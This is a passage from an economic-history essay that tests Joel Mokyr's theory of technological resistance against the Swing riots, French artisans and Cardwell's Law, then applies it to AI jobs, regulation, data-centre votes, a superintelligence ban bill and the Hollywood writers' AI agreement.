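That gap alone does not prove that the machines caused the riots. Farmers may have avoided the machines where they feared trouble, in which case the gap would understate the machines' effect, or some other local condition may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil as a natural experiment. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers found wheat harder to grow on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil. The heavy-soil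 parishes also had fewer riots in 1830–32, although soil had made no clear difference to unrest before then.

The soil comparison implies that each extra machine caused about 6.5 riots, which seems far too many when the average parish had 0.3. Incomplete records of the machines probably explain much of the excess. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes, or 11%, had an advertisement mentioning one. If the records were equally incomplete elsewhere, each known machine would represent about nine real ones, and each real machine would have caused about 0.7 riots.

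The method also assumes that soil affected the riots only through the machines. The harvest of 1830 was poor, and if it hurt wheat-growing parishes more than others, some of the apparent effect of the machines was due to the harvest.

The link between machines and riots was weaker where workers could find other work. In the half of parishes closer to manufacturing towns, it was a third as strong as in the more distant half. The link was stronger where enclosure, the conversion of common land into private farms, had left labourers with nothing but their wages. In an American Economic Association article, Voth compared the riots to a wildfire, saying that someone will always throw a match and the question is why the forest was dry.

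These results suggest changing Mokyr's first condition, which stresses specific skills. Threshing with a flail was unskilled work, but threshing machines still helped to cause the largest wave of unrest in English history. The labourers had a lot at stake because threshing was their main source of income in winter, and in this case that mattered more than how specialised their work was.

Caprettini and Voth's article tests whether machines caused unrest, not whether unrest stopped machines. The abstract of an earlier version, *Rage Against the Machines*, reports that farmers adopted fewer new machines and inventors took out fewer patents for decades in areas that had riots. The main text of the published article leaves this out. If the finding is right, it supports Mokyr's view that the rioters slowed the machines, but it fits poorly with his third condition because the authorities were firmly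 against the labourers. The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Farmers may have given up the machines anyway because the government could not guard every barn.

### French artisans

Mokyr suggests that the greater success of French resistance may help explain why Britain industrialised first. French carpenters long kept iron out of building. For much of the eighteenth century, papermakers used sabotage and arson to obstruct the Hollander, a machine that beat rags into pulp. Gunsmiths resisted Honoré Blanc, who was trying to make muskets from interchangeable parts around the time of the Revolution. In 1789, a crowd in St Etienne wrecked the workshop of Jacques Sauvade, a manufacturer interested in mechanising flatware production. About fifty years later, Barthélemy Thimonnier, who had invented a sewing machine, suffered a similar attack.

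British workers broke machines too, but Mokyr argues that their resistance was less effective because the British government consistently supported innovators, while French policy swung from the weak conservatism of the old monarchy to Napoleon's aggressive promotion of new technology. He admits that it is hard to measure how much more effective French resistance was, and he calls the effects of riots in the northern French wool trade unclear. A list of French failures also cannot show how many French inventions succeeded.

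Interchangeable parts and the sewing machine later transformed manufacturing in the United States. French artisans had therefore delayed the techniques in France but had not stopped them from spreading elsewhere.

### Cardwell's Law

Mokyr built a general theory on this difference between one country and many. People who come to depend on a new technique later form a vested interest against whatever might replace it. If they change the rules in their own favour, the next invention becomes harder to introduce. Mokyr (1994), in *Cardwell's Law and the political economy of technological progress*, simulated this struggle as a random process in which institutions adapt. Under fairly general conditions, a single economy eventually stagnated permanently.

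A simpler example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that in each generation a creative economy has a 10% chance of falling under the control of vested interests, and that it never recovers. The chance that it is still creative after 20 generations is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or 12%,

and it keeps falling towards zero.

Now add rival countries. An economy that blocks new techniques loses markets to those that accept them, and its rulers have a reason to overrule the vested interests. If this pressure gives a stagnant economy a 20% chance of recovering in each generation, then in the long run it is creative for

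0.2 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2/3 of the time,

as long as at least one rival remains creative. Mokyr's simulation led to a similar conclusion. Cardwell's Law could hold for every economy taken separately and still fail for a group of economies that compete.

The theory fits Mokyr's belief that progress in any one society is temporary and vulnerable, and that the rapid change of modern times is the historical exception. But it is hard to test against history. Under the law, no society stays creative for long, but "long" is undefined, so the decline of almost any leading country seems to confirm it.

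### Britain after 1850

Britain lost its technological lead within two generations of the mid-nineteenth century, and Mokyr thinks resistance played an important part. By then opponents worked through unions, which found ways to limit the effect of new techniques, and through schools that taught a low regard for technology. They rarely broke machines. In 1854 the engineer Joseph Whitworth reported that British workers were far more hostile to new technology than Americans, because they were more skilled, better organised and less mobile. Mokyr finds stiff resistance in shoemaking, shipbuilding, cotton spinning and printing.

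The government, which had once helped innovators against their opponents, now offered innovators no leadership. But Britain kept free trade, which limited what the opponents could achieve, since foreign firms could sell goods made by methods that British workers refused to use. Immigrants such as Marconi and Siemens also brought in new techniques.

Mokyr concedes that resistance was also strong in countries that overtook Britain, which weakens the argument that resistance explains Britain's decline. German inventors built the first cars, but blacksmiths, horse breeders and railway investors joined forces against the car, and by 1914 Germany made and owned far fewer cars than Britain or France. Germany still became a technological leader, so resistance in a few industries cannot by itself explain a country's decline.

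Mokyr's 2020 paper offers an explanation of Britain's slowdown that does not involve resistance. British craftsmen excelled at practical skills learned by doing, while continental Europeans were better at formal, written knowledge. As technology came to depend more on science, Britain's advantage mattered less. In 1992 Mokyr had already granted that calling resistance the main cause of the slowdown would be an exaggeration, but he thought it equally wrong to dismiss resistance merely because its effects are hard to measure and test. That warning is fair, but it leaves the size of the effect unknown.

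### Attitudes to innovation in 23,000 books

One recent study tries to measure resistance over a much longer period by looking at attitudes. In 1548, the English government threatened to imprison people who "doeth innovate" in church ceremonies, and as Stefanski (2026), in *When "Innovator" Was an Insult Rather Than a Compliment*, notes, "innovator" remained an accusation for more than two centuries. The research behind that article appears in Stefanski (2026), in *Cultural Capital and the Productivity of Ideas*. Stefanski used language models to read about 23,000 Western books and judge whether each passage endorsed or rejected certain values. He combined four of the scores into an index of resistance to new ideas:

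(deference to authority + fear of uncertainty) / (individualism + long-term orientation)

The index was (77.4 + 84.5) / (36.8 + 42.2) = 2.05 in the year 1000 and (55.2 + 64.4) / (50.5 + 67.5) = 1.01 in 1920, a fall of 51%. The steepest fall in any hundred years came between 1130 and 1230, well before the change in Europe's intellectual culture, which Mokyr's later work places after 1500.

Some of Stefanski's checks are more convincing than others. Fourteen literary scholars compared pairs of books without seeing the scores. When they knew both books and saw a difference, they agreed with the models 93% of the time. The decline also appeared in a separate collection of about 5,000 books. But the scores for different countries correlated only weakly with modern surveys of national values, averaging 0.061 across Europe and North America.

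Stefanski also compared 13 countries and found that more notable scientists and inventors were born where the index had fallen further. He used that relationship in a growth model and calculated that productivity in 1920 was 1.78 times what it would have been if the index had stayed at its level in the year 1000. The result is uncertain with so few countries, and in some of his tests it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He found a similar pattern for people famous for holding state power, so the index may reflect something broader than openness to invention.

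The study is more relevant to Mokyr's later work on culture than to his theory of vested interests. In *Culture and the Great Escape*, Voth warns that claims about the influence of high culture tend to rest on introspection and anecdote, though he expects language models to help test them. The books Stefanski studied record what educated people praised and condemned, and hardly any croppers or threshers wrote books that survived. Parliament could grow friendlier to invention while the people who stood to lose from it grew more desperate, and England's worst machine-breaking came centuries after the index had begun to fall.

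## What the argument says about AI, and where it strains

Mokyr has spoken about AI often since he won the Nobel Prize, mostly about its uses in science and about governments that may not keep up with it. He has said little about groups that might try to block it. Most attempts to apply his 1990s theory to AI have come from other people.

### Mokyr on jobs

Mokyr's view of jobs has hardly changed in a decade. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015), which he wrote with Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth, examines three old fears: that machines will leave people without work, that they will dehumanise work, and that the great inventions are in the past. The three economists concluded that predictions of lasting mass unemployment had been wrong, though displaced workers had suffered real losses.

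Mokyr gave the same answer about AI in a November 2025 interview with Aventine, *What History Tells Us About the Promise of AI*. He worries about a shortage of workers, not of jobs, because populations are ageing, people work fewer hours over a lifetime, and the rise in women's employment that used to offset this has ended. He also expects new occupations that nobody can imagine yet, much as his grandmother in 1910 could not have imagined a video game designer.

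A labour shortage helps displaced workers only if jobs disappear slowly enough. Suppose a country starts with as many jobs as workers, and its workforce shrinks by 1% a year. If AI removes 2% of jobs a year and new occupations add 1%, the number of jobs falls at the same rate as the workforce, and every worker still has a job. If AI removes 4% a year, almost 10% of workers have no job after five years.

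In Marketplace's *Nobel laureate Joel Mokyr on innovation, AI, and humans messing things up* (October 2025), Mokyr acknowledged that earlier changes came slowly enough for labour relations and the organisation of work to adjust, and that societies could be in trouble if change came much faster. He recommended more flexible training, but he thinks little can be done for the losers and calls their losses the price of progress. In his February 2026 interview with Conversations with Tyler, he said that British living standards in 1840 were probably not much higher than in 1760. He added that industrialisation was very good for the grandchildren of the people who lived through it, but that is no reassurance to a 55-year-old worker deciding whether to oppose a machine.

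He also told Kulke that AI cannot replace human intelligence because it lacks human drives, and asked whether it could compose a symphony while suffering from unrequited love, as Berlioz did. But a machine can take over a task without sharing people's reasons for doing it, as the power loom did with weaving.

### Mokyr on danger

Mokyr's fullest statement on danger is *Is Technology Our Enemy?* (2025), a short essay that he wrote in 2023 and that Bocconi University in Milan republished when he won the prize. He uses Edward Tenner's term "bite-back" for the unexpected, usually harmful effects of an invention. These effects are likely when people use a technique before they understand why it works. He writes that nobody knows enough about AI to estimate how probable different outcomes are, as experts can for climate change.

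Mokyr describes a contest in which autocrats and criminals use AI for surveillance or theft and get around each new safeguard. He also fears that AI could permanently erode trust in institutions and sources of information, which might destroy democratic civil society. But he finds it hard to see how AI could threaten human survival the way thermonuclear weapons do.

He has since sounded more confident. He told Marketplace that he did not think any of the pessimistic predictions about AI would come true. In March 2026 the host of Freakonomics Radio asked him to name today's equivalent of the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and suggested AI as one possibility. According to the transcript in Metacast's *This Is How Progress Happens* (2026), Mokyr chose nuclear weapons, though he added that people were probably misusing AI already.

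These statements are hard to reconcile. If nobody can estimate the effects of AI, nobody can rule out bad ones. Mokyr is optimistic because people have usually repaired the damage their inventions caused. That record is less reassuring given what he calls the Pandora effect, the difficulty of unlearning a technique. People also can't repair permanent damage, and the essay allows for one permanent harm, the loss of trust.

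He worries more about institutions. In the slides for his Nobel lecture of December 2025, *The Past and Future of Innovation*, he compares them to species, which can adapt to a slowly changing environment but may die out after a sudden shock. Even so, he does not conclude that AI should slow down, because he thinks the world urgently needs new technology. The published lecture, which Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable?* (2026) quotes at length, names climate change and ageing populations as the great threats and counts machine learning among the tools for meeting them. In Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Joel Mokyr* (2025), he says that coping with a changing climate would be very hard without AI.

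### Mokyr on regulation and resistance

Mokyr has not proposed rules for AI. In the 2023 essay, he makes the general argument that whoever causes a harm has no incentive to fix it when it falls on a large population, so regulators or courts have to compel them. In the Nobel interview, he asked who was going to control and regulate AI, but did not answer the question. In his lecture slides, he calls for a "goldilocks" government, neither too controlling nor too absent, but as a condition for innovation in general.

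Two stronger statements are other people's summaries of his views. *Will AI drive the next wave of innovation—or stall it?*, an account by the Shanghai business school CEIBS of a speech he gave there in March 2026, links great scientific advances to AI that is properly "regulated and directed". Chicago Booth Review's editors write in *What a Nobel Laureate Fears More than AI*, a podcast of November 2026, that his prescription is not caution and that he wants to move faster. On the podcast, Mokyr himself calls investment in AI "something of a speculative bubble", which he does not consider abnormal.

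Mokyr does not call AI regulation Luddism in any of these texts or interviews. He comes closest on a slide about misinformation, where he lists "technophobic hysteria peddlers" beside anti-vaccine movements and advocates of "de-growth". He names nobody on the slide and does not mention regulation.

Mokyr's remarks on resistance concern hostile ideas and bad government much more than vested interests. He told Aventine that a minority has always thought science dangerous, and that the best answer is that science works. He expected American cuts to research funding to push innovation towards China and Europe without stopping it. His simulation had suggested this same escape from Cardwell's Law. He also said in the interview that the market has typically decided which techniques people adopt. But in the 1990s he had written that few economies left the choice to the market alone, and his whole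 theory of resistance depended on that claim.

### How others use the history

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that any deceleration of AI would cost lives. He put Mokyr on a reading list at the end but cited no particular argument of Mokyr's. Deseret News' *Hope from the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics* (2025) compares fears about today's technology with those of the 1750s and presents the laureates' work as a reason for hope. Schlott (2026) appeals to the same history in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute.

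Such appeals leave out Mokyr's own warning that most inventions are duds. People remember the techniques that survived, so a list of famous inventions makes past fears look more foolish than they were. Yglesias (2026), in *Technological progress isn’t always good*, accepts that the Luddites were wrong but denies that opponents of new technology always are. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey warns that entrenched institutions can block progress, but he also says in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Human Progress Is Not Inevitable* that not every technology is good.

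Critics of AI companies have adopted the Luddite name. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) presents the machine-breakers as opponents of concentrated control, and Nichols (2026) writes in *As AI Breathes Down Our Necks, It’s Time for a Luddite Renaissance* that they longed to stay human. Mokyr complained that Kirkpatrick Sale gave desperate textile workers the ideals of modern activists. The same complaint applies to both of these pieces, though it does not show that the modern ideals are mistaken.

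### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November 2026, by CNBC's count, voters in 10 American states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, which house the computers that run AI. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Northeastern University's *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intelligence* describes similar worries in western New York, where people compared a proposed project to the pollution from a former coke plant.

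In Mokyr's terms, the losers from a data centre are its neighbours, their loss is damage to common resources, and the decision rule is a popular vote. In the earlier illustration, a referendum adopted the new loom because buyers of cloth outnumbered weavers. With a data centre, the result depends on which area officials allow to vote. Suppose the project costs 1,000 local households 300 a year each and is worth 1 a year to each of a million users elsewhere. The gain of 1,000,000 exceeds the loss of 300,000, and a national referendum would approve the project. A town referendum would reject it, because the town's residents include nearly all the losers and few of the winners.

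The company could pay every household 400, and the users' gain would still cover the cost. Compensation is easier here than in most of Mokyr's cases, because people who live beside a data centre are easy to find. A town that still refuses such an offer either doubts the company's figures or objects to something money does not make up for.

The voters can still use AI, since a town without a data centre can use one in another state. Nichols reports that in December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on building the data centres behind what he described as an unregulated sprint. Sanders wants to restrain the technology itself by restricting the buildings, and he thinks this should be decided nationally.

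### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took that aim further in September 2026 with a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it.

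The decision rule is that an authorised body decides, first the legislature and then the new department. A disaster caused by superintelligent AI could harm everyone, so the sponsors' case does not depend on saving one trade. By the logic of the Pandora effect, wanting to prevent such a disaster is rational in principle.

Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how much danger it removes. Suppose a four-year pause costs 5 a year in lost benefits, or 20 in all, and a disaster would cost 10,000. The pause pays if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than

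20 / 10,000 = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points.

If rival countries carry on and a pause in one country removes only a quarter of the danger that a worldwide pause would, the worldwide pause would have to lower the chance by more than 0.8 points for the national one to be worthwhile. Supporters of the bill therefore need an estimate of the danger and a reason to think that a pause would reduce it, for example that researchers would use the time to make systems safer or that other countries would join. Mokyr says nobody can yet make the estimate, which weakens the argument for the ban and the argument for ignoring the danger equally.

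### Hollywood's writers

The Writers Guild of America, the union of film and television writers, won limits on AI in 2023 after a 148-day strike. According to the guild's summary of the agreement, studios may not treat AI output as literary or source material, which protects writers' credits and pay. Studios also may not require writers to use AI, and must disclose any AI-generated material they give them. Writers may still use AI if the studio consents.

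This case fits Mokyr's theory best. Screenwriting is a specific skill, the writers already had an organisation built to bargain over pay, and they used a strike to get what they could not get by declining to buy a product. The decision rule fits less well, because a union contract with employers is not a market test, a public vote or the ruling of an authorised body, though it resembles such a ruling for the companies that sign it.

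Hollywood's writers demanded terms for accepting AI, as the British cotton unions had for machines, rather than trying to keep it out of their trade altogether. Those terms do not bind producers outside the agreement, who may use AI as they like. If audiences come to prefer those producers' cheaper work, the writers could end up like the West Country cloth workers, who kept machines out and lost the trade to mills elsewhere.

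### Concentrated losers and diffuse dangers

The theory explains the towns and the writers fairly well because in both cases a limited group bears a visible loss. It also gives a reason to watch established AI companies. If the government required a costly licence to train advanced models, large firms could afford it more easily than newcomers. A safety rule could then protect their market from competition, much as meat inspection was meant to protect American packers. The superintelligence bill fits this pattern poorly because its ban would apply to the leading companies' own projects.

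Some AI developers have themselves asked for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as its makers intend). The motive may be selfish, since a leading company could profit from a slowdown that held back its rivals. But a delay that binds only one company gives its rivals time to catch up. A better test of motive would be whether a company supports rules that burden it at least as much as they burden newcomers.

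Concern about speed also extends beyond people with jobs to protect. Reuters' *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action on AI's economic impact* (2026) describes a July statement whose signatories included 15 Nobel laureates and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The signatories asked governments and technology leaders to prepare for effects such as large-scale job losses. Anton Korinek, the economist who organised the statement with three colleagues, said that steam, electricity and computers had given societies decades to adapt, while AI might allow only a few years. His concern is close to Mokyr's worry about institutions, though the signatories saw a more urgent need to act.

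Mokyr's theory is harder to apply to dangers that everyone shares. If small groups with large stakes organise best, people will rarely organise against a risk they share with billions of others, while the few companies that expect to profit will have a strong incentive to lobby. His theory therefore predicts too little resistance to that kind of harm, rather than too much. His remark that polluters must be compelled to fix damage spread over a large population rests on the same reasoning.

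In Mokyr's account of Cardwell's Law, competition between countries sustains progress by punishing those that block useful techniques. But if a technique endangers people across borders, the same pressure discourages any one country from halting it. In his lecture, Mokyr calls political fragmentation a "knife-edge" problem because rivalry between states has helped science but also led to war in August 1914.

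### Acemoglu and Johnson on the direction of technology

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson raise a different objection in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that societies can choose among several paths for a technology, and that unions, voters and other groups outside the elite have often had to push for the paths that benefit most people. If they are right, resistance can improve a technology, not just delay it.

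Acemoglu and Johnson find evidence in the same English cloth trade that Mokyr studied. According to a summary of a related paper of theirs in the Chinese outlet 潮新闻's *AI给人类世界带来了什么，听听诺奖得主怎么说* (2026), mechanical spinning raised wages for a time because it created work for weavers. When machines took over weaving and no new work replaced it, real wages fell by half and took a generation to recover. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that workers gain if automation comes with new tasks and they have enough bargaining power to claim a share. Acemoglu now argues for "pro-worker" AI, which would make human skill more valuable. Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026) defends him from the left but finds his proposals too vague.

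The objection shows a limit of Mokyr's formula, which covers only the choice between accepting and rejecting a single new technique. In the earlier illustration, a loom gave ninety buyers 5 each and cost ten weavers 30 each, for a net gain of 150. Suppose engineers could instead build a loom that gave buyers 4 each and cost weavers only 5 each. The net gain would be 360 − 50 = 310. Buyers would still choose the original loom because its cloth is cheaper, so society would get the better one only if the weavers had the power to insist on it. If they had enough power to block both looms, they might do that instead. The Hollywood agreement is an attempt to get the equivalent of the better loom, since it lets writers use AI but makes it harder for studios to replace writers with AI.

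Mokyr has not answered this objection directly. In the 2023 essay, he credits *Power and Progress* with raising the questions of who decides whether to adopt an invention and whether that person's interests match society's, then treats bite-back as a separate problem. He agrees with part of the complaint about distribution. On Freakonomics Radio he said that he did not mind a small elite driving progress as long as the benefits were shared by everyone, and added, according to Metacast, "And they are not." But he attributes slow wage growth during the Industrial Revolution partly to rapid population growth, which left each worker with more children to feed, whereas Acemoglu and Johnson stress machines and bargaining power.

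Mokyr comes closest to a reply in his doubts about prediction. To steer a technology early, people must know which version will help workers and which will harm them, and he thinks inventions regularly surprise everyone. Acemoglu and Johnson can answer that workers don't need to foresee everything if they keep enough power to renegotiate as the effects appear. The writers' contract allows this because it expires and the guild can then bargain again.
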